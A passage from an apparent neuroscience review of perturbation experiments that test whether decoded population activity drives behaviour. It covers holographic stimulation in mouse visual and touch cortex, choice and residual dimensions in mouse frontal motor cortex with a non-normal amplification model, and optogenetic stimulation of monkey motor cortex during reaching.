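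They then set one area's activity to zero in the model, which predicted that silencing visual cortex would lead to more turns in the wrong direction and silencing MOs would not. The results of a further experiment broadly matched these predictions. This is much better evidence for a readout than a good fit to choices alone, because the model was tested on an intervention that was not used to fit it. However, the weights apply to whole areas, so they don't show which neurons within visual cortex the mouse relies on.

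The null result in motor cortex has the usual limitations, since the opposite hemisphere might compensate within a trial, or the decision to move might depend on a signal so widespread that silencing one site barely weakens it. Zatka-Haas and colleagues suggest silencing several regions at once.

### When silencing disturbs healthy areas

A positive result from silencing can be misleading too. Suddenly silencing an area removes its input to other areas, which may then stop working normally even if they do not need the information in that input. Jeurissen and colleagues cite Otchy and colleagues (2015) as evidence that losing a function after silencing does not necessarily mean the silenced tissue performs that function.

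Otchy and colleagues compared brief silencing with permanent damage to the same area. In rats, silencing motor cortex badly disrupted a learned sequence of movements, and in songbirds, silencing an area called Nif disrupted the song. When they destroyed these areas instead, both skills eventually recovered without retraining. In the birds, they traced the disruption to HVC, a song-control area that receives input from Nif. HVC's activity became abnormal after the loss of Nif and returned to normal within days, as the song recovered, apparently because its neurons had adjusted to the missing input. The song therefore depended on HVC being in a normal state, not on any particular information from Nif.

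Zatka-Haas and colleagues considered whether silencing MOs might similarly have affected choices by disturbing visual cortex. They think this is unlikely, because the effect of silencing MOs peaked about 50 milliseconds after the effect of silencing visual cortex had ended.

The large deficit that Katz and colleagues found after silencing MT raises the same question. The deficit was confined to one part of the visual field, which rules out a general disturbance, but a downstream area with a similar map could still have lost the input it needs to work normally in that part of the map. The stimulation experiments are better evidence that MT's role is not merely permissive, because the current biased choices toward the preferred direction of the stimulated column.

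## Mouse sensory cortex: activating chosen neurons with holographic light

Electrodes worked in MT and the face patches because neighboring neurons there have similar preferences. In mouse primary visual cortex (V1), neurons that prefer vertical stripes are instead mixed with neurons that prefer horizontal ones. Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement as "salt-and-pepper" in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*. An electrode would excite both kinds in roughly equal numbers, and their effects on a mouse's judgments of orientation would mostly cancel.

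Holographic stimulation can excite vertical-preferring neurons and spare most of their neighbors, but it reaches so few cells that the direct change in activity is still far from the coding direction. Suppose an area contains 500 neurons of each kind, and switching the stripes from horizontal to vertical raises the rate of every vertical-preferring neuron and lowers that of every horizontal-preferring one by the same amount. Raising the rates of 30 vertical-preferring neurons equally then has a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the coding direction, an angle of about 80 degrees. For 30 neurons picked at random, the similarity is zero on average, which makes a random group of the same size a natural control. The stimulated neurons also excite and suppress others, so experimenters have to measure how the activity of the whole population changes.

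The experiments follow a common procedure. While the mouse sees or feels a range of stimuli, a two-photon microscope images neurons that carry a calcium indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires. The experimenters classify the neurons by their responses and test which ones the laser can activate, since not every cell makes enough of both the indicator and the opsin. They then stimulate selected groups on a random subset of trials and keep imaging to check the result, because some targets fail to respond. In one of the touch experiments described below, an average of 19 out of 30 targets responded.

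### Replaying vertical and horizontal stripes

Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, stimulated neurons in layer 2/3 of V1, near the surface, and in the deeper layer 5. They began with four mice that had not learned any task. In each mouse, they picked about 30 neurons that preferred vertical stripes, about 30 that preferred horizontal stripes, and two random groups of the same size.

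To find out what the stimulation did to the rest of the population, they trained a logistic regression decoder to tell vertical from horizontal stripes, using only responses to real stripes. They excluded every neuron they had ever stimulated and any neuron close to a target, on average 46 percent of the cells. They then applied the same decoder to trials with stimulation and no stripes. It was much more accurate at identifying which of the two tuned groups they had stimulated than which of the two random groups. For random groups, it did no better than on trials without stimulation (p = 0.46).

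Exciting a few dozen tuned neurons therefore moved the activity of many other neurons along the axis that separates real stripes. Neurons in layer 2/3 of V1 connect more strongly to others with similar tuning, which probably explains part of the effect. However, the decoder tests only whether the evoked activity resembles a visual response, not whether a mouse uses it.

Seven other mice learned to lick when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones. The tuned groups in these mice had about 40 neurons each. On some trials, Marshel and colleagues stimulated one of the groups without showing any stripes, and rewarded or punished the mouse as if it had seen the stripes that most strongly activated that group.

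Only one of the seven mice responded correctly in the first session. The other six then had several sessions in which the stimulation accompanied faint stripes, whose contrast rose from 2 to 5 percent. Stimulating the matching neurons made these stripes easier to discriminate. Within two more sessions, all six mice could tell the two tuned groups apart without any stripes. The five mice that continued for several weeks were correct on 89 percent of these trials, compared with 91 percent of trials with real stripes.

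The need for training complicates the result. Because the mice earned rewards for responding correctly to the stimulation, they might have learned to tell two arbitrary sensations apart. Random groups are a check on this, since they went through the same pairing with stripes and the same rewards. Only one of six mice could discriminate them right after the pairing sessions, though three of the seven eventually learned to. So mice can learn to detect and use stimulation as such, even when the neurons have no shared preference. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) treat this sensitivity as a subject in itself, in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*

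The best evidence that the mice used orientation signals comes from switching to new neurons. Marshel and colleagues moved the imaging planes by 30 micrometers and picked new groups by the same criteria. All three mice they tested discriminated the new tuned groups without another round of faint stripes. So did a fourth mouse, for which they never paired the new groups with any stripes. Performance did not carry over to new random groups, even though two of the four mice in that comparison had learned the old random groups.

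One reservation is that, in trained mice, the laser activated a smaller share of the random neurons than of the tuned ones, so the random groups were a weaker stimulus. Another is that some of the new tuned neurons may have been activated this way before. After the pairing sessions, stimulating the original groups recruited many more neurons with the same preference than it had earlier, and some of those could have ended up in the new groups. Even the random groups came to recruit neurons that preferred the stripes they had been paired with, so the training had changed the circuit as well as the animals' strategy.

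### How many neurons, and in which layer

Marshel and colleagues also stimulated smaller subsets of the tuned groups. The decoder's accuracy and the mice's performance both rose with the number of neurons stimulated, and the decoder was nearly perfect with about 20 or more. In their theoretical model, stimulating on the order of √N cells is enough to trigger a response in a group of N similarly tuned cells, without the group constantly firing spontaneously.

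Stimulating layer 5 neurons was more effective than stimulating the same number of layer 2/3 neurons, as measured by both the decoder's output and the mice's behavior. Stimulating layer 2/3 also recruited similarly tuned neurons in both layers, while stimulating layer 5 recruited them only within layer 5. These results would make sense if layer 5, which sends signals to other parts of the brain, is closer to the output that drives behavior.

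The two most sensitive mice could apparently discriminate groups of just two layer 5 neurons, based on 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other, with p-values just under 0.04. No mouse could discriminate single neurons.

Across mice and conditions, the decoder's accuracy accounted for 66 percent of the variance in the animals' performance. This correlation may largely reflect one difference between conditions, because accuracy was near its maximum for real stripes and tuned groups and much lower for random groups. Sessions in which the mice mostly licked incorrectly provide better evidence that the decoded activity was visual. In those sessions, population activity followed the same path through the state space as in successful sessions, so it did not simply reflect the licks.

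### Random neurons that interfere

Activating a random group of neurons is not always a neutral control. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) also trained mice to lick for one orientation (the "Go" stimulus) and not for another (the "No-Go" stimulus). They scored performance as the percentage of Go trials with a lick minus the percentage of No-Go trials with a lick. In layer 2/3 of V1, they identified a Go ensemble of about 14 neurons that tended to fire together when the Go stimulus appeared.

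Stimulating 6 to 13 randomly chosen neurons outside this ensemble during clearly visible Go stimuli lowered performance from 82 to 67 percent and made the mice slower to lick. Imaging showed that the number of Go neurons responding to the stimulus also fell, from 6.3 to 1.3, which may explain the worse performance. The stimulated cells presumably drove inhibitory neurons that suppressed the Go neurons. So stimulation that nominally avoids the neurons carrying the signal can still move activity along the coding direction once the network reacts. Likewise, if pushing activity along a residual dimension affected behavior, that would not show that the readout gives the stimulated neurons any weight.

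Carrillo-Reid and colleagues then tried to strengthen the Go ensemble. They used a statistical model of which neurons fire together to identify "pattern completion" neurons, whose activity best predicted that of the rest. Stimulating two of them during faint Go stimuli raised the number of active Go neurons from 4.2 to 9.7 on trials where the mouse responded correctly. Stimulating other members of the ensemble did not have this effect. Stimulating the pattern completion neurons also raised performance from 58 to 83 percent.

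A stronger Go ensemble could explain the additional correct licks, but not why the mice also licked less often for the No-Go stimulus, on 7.5 percent of trials instead of 17.7. Stimulation had not made the No-Go ensemble any more reliable.

The paper also reports that stimulating two pattern completion neurons could trigger licking when the screen was gray, though far less reliably than stimulating the tuned groups did in the experiment by Marshel and colleagues. Only about 5 percent of stimulations recalled the full Go ensemble. Performance was 71 percent on those trials and 18 percent on trials with partial recall. This comparison is partly correlational because the experimenters sorted the trials by the network's response, which they did not control. A mouse that was alert and ready to lick might also have had a more excitable visual cortex.

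### Decision neurons and silent neurons in touch cortex

In both visual experiments, the stimulated neurons carried information about the stimulus. Sensory cortex also contains neurons that carry information about the upcoming choice, and holographic stimulation can test those separately. Experimenters who imaged layer 2/3 of touch cortex while mice discriminated textures found two small, intermingled populations. "Stimulus neurons" indicated the texture regardless of what the mouse did, and "decision neurons" indicated the choice regardless of the texture. The decision neurons acquired their signal as the mice learned the task, and the signal was inconclusive on trials when the mouse did not respond.

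Stimulating the decision neurons improved performance. This counts against the idea that choice signals in touch cortex only reflect a decision already made elsewhere, as they may in VIP. The signals could still originate as feedback, because neurons can receive a choice signal from another area and also contribute to the final decision.

In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) obtained a very different result in the same part of the cortex. Their mice felt whisker deflections on both sides of the face and licked left or right to report which deflection was stronger. Some mice had to lick on the side of the stronger deflection and others on the opposite side, which separated what the mice felt from the direction they licked.

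The researchers first used one-photon light, which excites neurons regardless of tuning. Strong pulses made mice report a whisker deflection on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere when the whiskers had not moved. The two groups of mice licked in opposite directions, each following its own rule, and got no reward for responding to the light, so they seem to have treated it as touch without being trained to. A much weaker pulse, paired with deflections that were hard to tell apart, increased reports of the opposite side by 17 percentage points, and silencing the cortex reduced them by 20 points.

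Gauld and colleagues then targeted groups of 30 neurons with holographic light. In each session, they took the neurons that responded to the laser and chose the 30 that most favored touch on the opposite side and the 30 that most favored the same side. Over 52 sessions, neither group shifted the average choice. Mice reported the opposite side on 56 percent of the difficult trials without holographic stimulation and on 56 or 58 percent with it, depending on the group.

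Choices did vary with the number of neurons that the laser activated (r = 0.30). The more cells responded, the more often the mouse reported touch on the opposite side. A regression separated the activated neurons by type:

| Activated neurons | Effect on choices (regression coefficient) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coding: no significant preference for either side | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Preferring the opposite side | 0.05 | 0.64 |
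| Preferring the same side | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The non-coding neurons made up 72 percent of the population and stayed silent, on average, throughout the normal task. Whisker deflections strongly reduced their response to the laser, which suggests that inhibition usually keeps them quiet during touch.

A decoder fitted to the recordings would give such neurons almost no weight, yet activating them seems to influence choices. These findings are compatible because we cannot tell from recordings made during a task how the brain weights a neuron that never fires in that task. If the mouse compares the total activity of its two hemispheres, every excitatory neuron in one hemisphere could contribute evidence of touch on the opposite side, whether or not it is normally active in the task.

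However, the experiment is a weak test of whether tuning matters. Few neurons responded well to both touch and the laser, so most of the targets were non-coding, and the two groups differed in selectivity by only 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is no preference and 1 is a perfect preference. Experimenters have chosen neurons by decoder weight in the striatum, but Gauld and colleagues assessed neurons one at a time. Their closest measures to decoder weight were each group's selectivity and choice probability, and neither predicted the effect on choices.

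The correlation with the number of active cells is modest too, accounting for about 9 percent of the variance. It held when the researchers compared the two groups within a session, so differences between mice or days can't fully explain it. Gauld and colleagues measured a bias, although they describe the effect as enhanced perception. They rewarded half of the difficult trials at random, so these trials do not show whether the mice became more accurate.

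### The same push on different trials

All these experiments average over trials in which the mouse may have been in very different states. Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, trained 12 mice to lick when a small patch of stripes appeared. On some trials, they stimulated about 20 V1 neurons that preferred the stripes' orientation. They split each session into a more engaged and a less engaged half, based on the mouse's pupil size and how synchronously its neurons fired before the stimulus.

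When the mice were more engaged, stimulation improved their detection of stripes at 2 percent contrast and worsened it at 10 percent. Stimulation had no reliable effect when they were less engaged, though they still performed the task well. An experimenter who used a single intermediate contrast, or combined all the trials, could easily have missed these neurons' influence.

The linear approximation v · s can't account for this reversal between low and high contrast, but imaging suggests a possible explanation. Stimulation suppressed other neurons, and as the contrast rose, it increasingly suppressed those that responded most like the targets. The added activity may outweigh the loss of real visual signals when the stripes are faint, but not when they are stronger. In the engaged state, changes in the activity of these similar neurons also correlated with changes in detection.

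The reason engagement matters is less clear. The laser evoked about a fifth more activity in the targeted neurons when the mice were more engaged, but suppression of the surrounding neurons was about the same in both states. Russell and colleagues think the main difference is downstream, and that less engaged mice may rely more on visual pathways outside the cortex.

### Stimulation triggered by the decoder

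If the effect of stimulation depends on what the population is already doing, experimenters could wait for a particular population state before they stimulate. Zhang and colleagues built a system in 2025 that makes this possible. It extracts the activity of up to a few hundred neurons from each image in about 15 milliseconds, well within the 33 milliseconds between images. It then computes a weighted sum of that activity and can trigger holographic stimulation if the sum crosses a threshold.

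In the main demonstration, seven mice touched smooth or rough sandpaper with their whiskers and licked one of two spouts after a sound. Zhang and colleagues recorded from touch cortex in a baseline session and fitted a linear decoder to predict whether the mouse would choose correctly. In later trials, the system ran the decoder about half a second before the sound.

On a random half of the trials where the decoder predicted an error, the system stimulated neurons that preferred the sandpaper actually present. On a third of the trials where it predicted a correct choice, the system stimulated neurons that preferred the other sandpaper. The remaining trials with the same prediction were controls. Matching the prediction matters because trials that a decoder flags as likely errors differ from ordinary trials even without stimulation.

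Stimulation shifted the population's activity along the choice decoder's axis in the intended directions, but the mice's choices did not change. The experiment therefore shows that stimulation guided by a decoder can shift the decoded activity while an animal is making a decision, but it provides no evidence that this activity influences the decision.

The result also does not establish that the direction has no causal effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that choice signals in touch cortex are sparse and that a simple linear decoder captures them poorly, so they may have stimulated along an axis that only loosely matched the real choice signal. The way they selected neurons may also have mattered. They compared responses to the two sandpapers on correct trials, when texture and choice always go together, so they could not separate stimulus neurons from decision neurons. Stimulating decision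 neurons was what had improved performance in the earlier texture experiment. Another possible reason is that the light came on too late, since the mice had been touching the sandpaper for more than a second and some may already have made up their minds.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be more informative in areas where activity diverges clearly before different choices. They suggest, for example, the frontal motor cortex, where other experimenters have already used holographic stimulation while mice plan which way to lick.

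## Planned licking in mice: the choice dimension of frontal motor cortex

The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) is a frontal area that mice need for planning licks. Experimenters usually study it with a delayed-response task, in which the position of a pole touching the mouse's whiskers or the pitch of a tone signals whether to lick left or right. The mouse must then wait a second or more for a go cue. During this delay the stimulus is over and the lick has not begun, so any difference in activity between left and right trials must come from the mouse's memory or plan, or from small movements it makes while waiting. Thomas, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex*, checked for such movements by predicting each neuron's firing from videos of the mouse's face and subtracting the predictions. The remaining activity still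 differed between left and right trials.

The choice dimension is a weighted sum of ALM firing rates that separates left from right trials late in the delay. Activity along it ramps in opposite directions before left and right licks and predicts the lick well before the mouse moves.

As in mouse V1, neurons with opposite preferences are mixed together in ALM, and each hemisphere contains roughly equal numbers of "left" and "right" neurons. Yet silencing ALM on one side during the delay impairs licks toward the opposite side. Neuroscience News' *Left or Right?* describes how Karel Svoboda's group explained this in 2015. Pyramidal tract neurons, a small minority of ALM cells that send axons to the brain's motor centers, were active only before movements to the opposite side. Stimulating them while the mouse was planning made it lick to the opposite side much more often. Some choice signals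 in ALM therefore influence the lick, but the choice dimension draws on all the recorded neurons, of which these cells are only a few.

### Recovery after silencing one hemisphere

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced ALM with light while mice were planning a lick. The activity that drives specific future movements quickly returned to its normal course after they silenced one hemisphere, but the difference between left and right trials did not return after they silenced both. Mice lick roughly at random after brief silencing of both sides, although the population state still predicts the direction of each lick.

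Each hemisphere seems to have a copy of the plan that can restore the other's. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the fibers connecting the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain its preparatory activity alone. A hemisphere therefore needs the other only to recover a lost plan. This recovery happens within a single delay, whereas monkeys needed hundreds of trials to compensate for the loss of LIP.

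This kind of correction makes it harder to test whether the brain uses a decoded direction. If activity along the choice dimension has returned to normal by the go cue, the lick should be normal too, even if the readout depends entirely on that dimension. A perturbation that has no effect on behavior is therefore informative only if recordings show that the activity was still displaced when the mouse began to move.

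Fast correction may even be a sign that a direction affects the movement. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* starts from the idea that the brain only needs to correct errors in preparatory activity that would alter the coming movement. Its model of motor cortex and thalamus predicts that activity recovers selectively along the directions that affect the movement, which fits what Li and colleagues found in mice.

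### Two end states

Neurons usually respond to an input for only about 20 milliseconds, so some mechanism must maintain the plan for the rest of the delay. Inagaki, Svoboda and their colleagues looked for it in ALM. They first tested whether individual cells keep themselves active, as the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) recounts. They recorded from inside the cells and injected current, but found no sign that the cells became slower or fired more bursts during the delay. This left the connections between cells as the likely explanation.

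A network can hold a signal with attractors, which are states that activity returns to after a small disturbance. In a continuous attractor, activity can rest anywhere along a line of states, so random noise should move it farther from its starting point and make it more variable across trials as the delay goes on. With two discrete attractors, activity settles into one of two states. Recordings from ALM fit two discrete attractors better. Activity became less variable during the delay, and when the researchers disturbed it with light, it returned to the left or the right pattern.

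Occasionally the disturbance moved activity to the wrong end state, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. Behavior therefore changed when the displacement lasted but not when it faded. This is good evidence that the end states are closely tied to the lick, but weaker evidence about the choice dimension itself, because the light affected many neurons at once and could have changed the outcome by displacing activity along some other dimension.

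Discrete attractors also make the effect of a push depend sharply on its size. A push that stops short of the ridge between the valleys has almost no lasting effect, while one just large enough to cross it reverses the choice. If only the choice dimension mattered, pushes early in the delay should reverse choices most easily, because activity would be closest to the ridge before the left and right trials had moved far apart.

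### Stimulating fewer than ten neurons

In 2021, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann made much smaller interventions. They recorded from ALM neurons during the task, then used holographic light to excite groups of fewer than ten. The neurons that responded to the stimulation were sparse and lay within about 100 micrometers of the stimulated cells, and neurons with similar selectivity were more likely to be coupled. Activity in both the stimulated and the coupled cells outlasted the light by seconds. Although the stimulation ended seconds before the lick, it biased the mouse's choice in a direction that the researchers could predict from the selectivity of the perturbed neurons.

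Exciting so few cells can bias a choice, even though activity recovers from the silencing of a whole hemisphere. The amount of activity changed is evidently a poor guide to its influence on the lick. In 2023, Daie, Fontolan and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*. They used recordings to estimate how much a unit of activity in each direction of the population's state space influences the choice. The difference between left and right trials grew as it passed through a sequence of these directions. The early directions carried little of the difference but had a large estimated influence on behavior, while the late directions, from which a decoder would most easily read the choice, had little influence.

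A neuron's estimated influence on choice was only weakly correlated with its choice selectivity. Many neurons that fired more before one choice were predicted to push the mouse toward the other. Exciting a few neurons that fire more before rightward choices could therefore bias the mouse to the left, even in a correctly performed experiment.

Shared noise can distort these estimates, just as it distorts choice probabilities. Daie and colleagues therefore checked them against the photostimulation experiments. Activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones, in sequence, and biased the choice as they had predicted. These results directly support the influence of the early directions and explain how the effect of stimulating a few cells can grow.

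### How a small signal can grow

Two variables are enough to show the mechanism. Let e be activity along an early direction and c activity along the choice dimension, both measured relative to a neutral state:

de/dt = −e

dc/dt = −c + 10e

Both variables decay at the same rate when left alone, and e drives c but not the reverse. Time is in units of the decay time constant. After a unit push on e, e = exp(−t) and c = 10t exp(−t), so c rises to about 3.7 at t = 1 before it fades, even though e only shrinks. After a unit push on c, e stays at zero and c decays as exp(−t).

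Mathematicians call such a system non-normal. Writing the equations as a matrix gives

M = [−1, 0; 10, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues of M are −1. In a normal system, whose matrix gives the same result whether it multiplies its transpose from the left or the right, negative eigenvalues would guarantee that every disturbance shrinks from the start. Here they only guarantee that it shrinks eventually. The one-way connection from e to c causes the temporary growth, which is why researchers describe it as feedforward amplification even when it takes place within a single recurrent network.

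Suppose the stimulus sets e to 0.1 on right trials and −0.1 on left trials, with c starting at zero. At t = 1, e has shrunk to ±0.04 and c has reached ±0.37. If both variables are equally noisy and their noise is independent, a linear decoder fitted at this point will give c ten times as much weight as e. But a push of −0.2 on e at the start turns a right trial into a left one, while a push on c at the same moment would have to be ten times as large to change c by as much at t = 1.

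The formula v · s from the two-neuron example assumed that the brain reads out the population state at the moment of the push. If the push comes a time T before the readout, its effect is instead

v · G(T)s

where G(T) is a matrix that describes what the network does to a disturbance over that time. Suppose that behavior depends only on c at the go cue, so that the readout v is exactly the choice dimension. The table shows how c changes at the go cue.

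| Time from push to go cue | Effect of a unit push on e | Effect of a unit push on c |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

An experimenter who pushed activity along c early would see almost no effect and might conclude that the decoder had found an inert direction, even though c was the readout in this case. Pushing activity along c just before the go cue would lead to the opposite conclusion.

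The toy system can also reproduce the neurons with paradoxical effects. One example is a neuron whose firing rate, relative to baseline, is 0.95c − 0.3e. At t = 1 its rate is 0.34 above baseline on right trials and 0.34 below on left trials, so it looks like a "right" neuron. Exciting it by one unit at the start adds 0.95 to c and subtracts 0.3 from e. By t = 1 most of the added c has gone, but the lowered e has driven c toward the left, and the net effect on c is −0.75.

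With only two variables, c fades soon after it peaks, whereas real choice activity in ALM lasts until the go cue. A longer chain of directions would delay the peak, but holding the signal indefinitely requires something like an attractor.

### Pushes in a network fitted to ALM

In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of amplification by fitting a recurrent network to recordings. They perturbed the fitted network rather than mice, so their results are predictions about what the same perturbations would do in ALM.

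The recordings came from 7,884 ALM neurons in 28 mice that heard a high or a low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and licked left or right. The researchers pooled neurons across sessions and fitted separate networks for the two hemispheres, with one model unit for each recorded neuron. Each unit's rate r_i follows

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ_i(Σ_j J_ij r_j + I_i)

where τ is 40 milliseconds, φ_i is a function that levels off at the neuron's maximum rate, and I_i is the input from the tone, the go cue and licking. The connections have a restricted form, J = UAUᵀ. The columns of U are a small number of directions at right angles to one another, and the matrix A determines how activity along each direction drives activity along the others.

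Three of these directions are coding dimensions. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to find the axes that best separated left from right trials during the sound, in the last 600 milliseconds of the delay and just after the go cue. They then trained the network to keep its coding dimensions close to these axes. The delay axis is the choice dimension. The remaining directions are residual dimensions, which training could set in any way that helped the network reproduce the recordings.

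A network with three dimensions explained nearly 90 percent of the variance in trial-averaged activity, but its dimensions were about 80 degrees away from the axes found in the data. Adding residual dimensions raised the explained variance only to 97 percent, but brought the coding dimensions much closer to those axes. Predictions for held-out trials were best with 10 to 12 total dimensions, and most of the analysis uses 10, 7 of them residual.

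The researchers then gave the network brief pushes of various sizes along each dimension at different times in the delay. Early pushes along the choice dimension mostly decayed, and activity returned to its previous path. Strong enough pushes along a few of the residual dimensions moved activity to the end state for the other choice. Each of these few dimensions accounted for only 1 to 4 percent of the variance. Some resembled known signals, such as a ramp common to both kinds of trial or the average firing rate, so a residual dimension can be related to the task.

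Real experiments target neurons, not dimensions, so Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also perturbed the 30 or fewer units most closely aligned with either the choice dimension or an influential residual dimension.

| | Units aligned with choice | Units aligned with a residual dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate in the delay | 14 spikes per second | 4 spikes per second |
| Difference between right and left trials | 15 spikes per second | 0.3 spikes per second |
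| Effect of perturbing them early in the delay | Choice signal dipped, then recovered | Perturbing 20 to 30 abolished the separation of left and right |

The fitted network implies that the second group would be the better target, at least early in the delay, even though anyone choosing targets by their selectivity would pick the first.

The interactions in A explain the difference. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues measured how far A departs from a normal matrix with an index that runs from 0 to 1. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of A and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the index is

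√(‖A‖² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖A‖

Without the decay terms, the one-way connection in the toy system scores 1. The fitted networks averaged 0.78, and the directions they amplified most lay mainly among the residual dimensions. O'Shea and colleagues have described non-normal dynamics in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys as well.

### When the choice dimension becomes sensitive

Pushes along the choice dimension became increasingly effective toward the end of the delay. If activity simply rolled down from a ridge along that one dimension, later pushes would have been less effective. The toy system is also sensitive to late pushes, because a late push on c has no time to decay. That can't be the whole explanation for the fitted network, because the researchers withheld the go cue and ran the simulation for another 0.9 seconds, which gave even the late pushes time to fade.

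A plausible explanation is that early in the delay, activity in other dimensions still favors the original choice and pushes activity along the choice dimension back to where it was. Later this drive weakens, and the choice depends more on which attractor the network is in. A large push along the choice dimension can then carry activity over the ridge between attractors. This would also explain Li and colleagues' results, since silencing both hemispheres should erase the residual activity along with the choice signal, so nothing would remain to restore it.

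Without a go cue, the fitted network settled into one of two stable states, or attractors, one for each choice. In recordings from trials where mice had to wait 1.8 seconds, activity along the choice dimension had leveled off by 1.2 seconds, as the model predicted. Amplification and attractors can therefore both explain ALM activity, with amplification dominating early in the delay and attractors later.

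*Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* found a similar order of events in prefrontal cortex, where activity quickly left the most amplifying directions and slowly entered the most persistent ones. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) likewise argue that neither attractor nor feedforward models alone can explain how the coding of a memory changes over time.

### How far to trust the fitted network

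The model network does not produce licks, so Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues counted a choice as flipped when activity along the choice dimension ended close to its usual end point for the other choice. This assumes that the choice dimension indicates the decision, as it does in recordings. Their claim that choice-selective neurons reflect the upcoming decision but do not control it is about how the decision develops during the delay. The simulations cannot test whether the structures that move the tongue respond to activity along the choice dimension, because the model leaves those structures out.

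A larger uncertainty is whether ALM would respond to the pushes as the network did. The researchers fitted the network to average activity on correct left and right trials, and five dimensions capture more than 95 percent of the variance in those averages. A push along a residual dimension may take the network to states that the recordings barely cover, where its behavior depends on the form of its equations and on how training extrapolated from the data. The effects were similar across hemispheres, random starting points and networks with 9 to 13 dimensions, so they are not specific to one fit, but all these networks share the same basic assumptions.

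In another control, pushes in random directions outside the network's ten dimensions had no effect on the choice. This result follows from the model's design, because with connections of the form UAUᵀ, activity outside those dimensions cannot drive other units. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues take it as evidence that the fitted dimensions are the causal ones, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since random directions in a real brain might well affect the choice.

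Errors that mice made on their own provide a further test. For a session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons, the researchers fitted a network in which each trial had its own small, constant input. A decoder used these inputs to distinguish correct trials from errors with 91 percent accuracy for left trials and 93 percent for right trials. Adding input along the decoder's axis turned the network's correct trials into errors. Input of the same size no longer reliably produced errors when it was confined to the coding dimensions, but inputs with a larger residual component did.

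This result is more closely tied to behavior, because the decoder was trained on real mistakes. But the trial-specific inputs were fitted to activity from the whole trial, including the response, so some of what distinguishes an error may result from licking the wrong way rather than cause it. Fitting the inputs only to activity before the go cue would help separate causes from consequences.

The most direct test would be to repeat the comparison in mice using holographic stimulation. Experimenters could choose one group of neurons aligned with the choice dimension and another aligned with an influential residual dimension, then stimulate each group early and late in the delay. The model predicts that stimulating the residual group will have the larger effect early on, and that stimulating the choice group will have as large an effect later. Matching the strength of stimulation would be important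 because the residual group normally fires at much lower rates.

### Moving the choice signal from the superior colliculus

Another way to change choice activity in ALM is to perturb a region connected to it. Thomas and colleagues did this in the superior colliculus, which receives input from ALM and sends signals back through the thalamus. Their mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited and then licked left or right.

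In each half of the colliculus, excitatory neurons mainly represent licks to the opposite side. Inhibitory neurons represent licks to the same side and suppress the excitatory ones. The two halves also inhibit each other, so raising activity on one side lowers it on the other. An experimenter can therefore shift the balance either way by exciting one of the two cell types, which is hard to do in ALM.

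Weakly activating excitatory neurons on one side before the go cue made mice more likely to lick to the opposite side later. Inhibiting the same region made them favor the side of the inhibition. Both effects grew stronger during the delay, and neither manipulation significantly changed reaction times or how the mice licked. Thomas and colleagues also recorded from ALM and found that choice activity there had shifted in a direction that depended on the manipulation, and that the shift persisted after the light went off.

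This perturbation caused a lasting shift in the choice signal, unlike most of the early pushes in the fitted network. One reason may be that it changed activity throughout the loop, leaving no intact copy of the original plan to correct the shift. Another may be that the signal from the colliculus enters ALM along residual dimensions. In a version of their model that included 1,932 thalamic neurons, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found that pushing thalamic activity along its own choice dimension had little effect on the decision, but pushing it along some residual dimensions disrupted the choice signal in ALM.

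The colliculus result does not establish that the shift in ALM caused the change in licking. The colliculus also sends axons to the brainstem region that controls the tongue, and stronger stimulation made mice lick early even when they were not doing the task. The weak stimulation ended well before the lick, which makes a direct motor effect less likely, but the colliculus itself could have maintained the altered plan. Preventing ALM's activity from shifting while stimulating the colliculus would show how much of the bias depends on cortex.

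## Reaching in monkeys: large displacements of motor cortex activity

The fitted ALM network suggests that a small push along the right direction can change behavior, but in reaching monkeys a very large push left the movement unchanged. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) stimulated the primary motor cortex (M1), which helps drive the muscles through the spinal cord, and the neighboring dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) in front of it, which is more involved in preparing reaches.

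At the start of each trial, the monkey touched the center of a screen. A target appeared 10 centimeters away in one of four directions, and after a delay of up to 0.8 seconds, a go cue signaled the monkey to reach for it. A virus had made excitatory neurons in M1 and PMd sensitive to light. On 40 to 45 percent of trials, the researchers applied a 200-millisecond light pulse before the target appeared, during the delay, at the go cue or just after the hand began to move. They stimulated one site in M1 and two in PMd in one monkey, and one site in PMd in the other.

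The light did not measurably change the path or speed of the reaches at any of these times. Its only clear effect on behavior was to delay the start of reaches slightly when it coincided with the go cue, by up to 12.6 milliseconds with light in PMd and 2.8 milliseconds with light in M1. The team had expected the light to disrupt ongoing movements, according to *Dr. Lea Duncker*, a Stories of WiN profile of one of the lead researchers.

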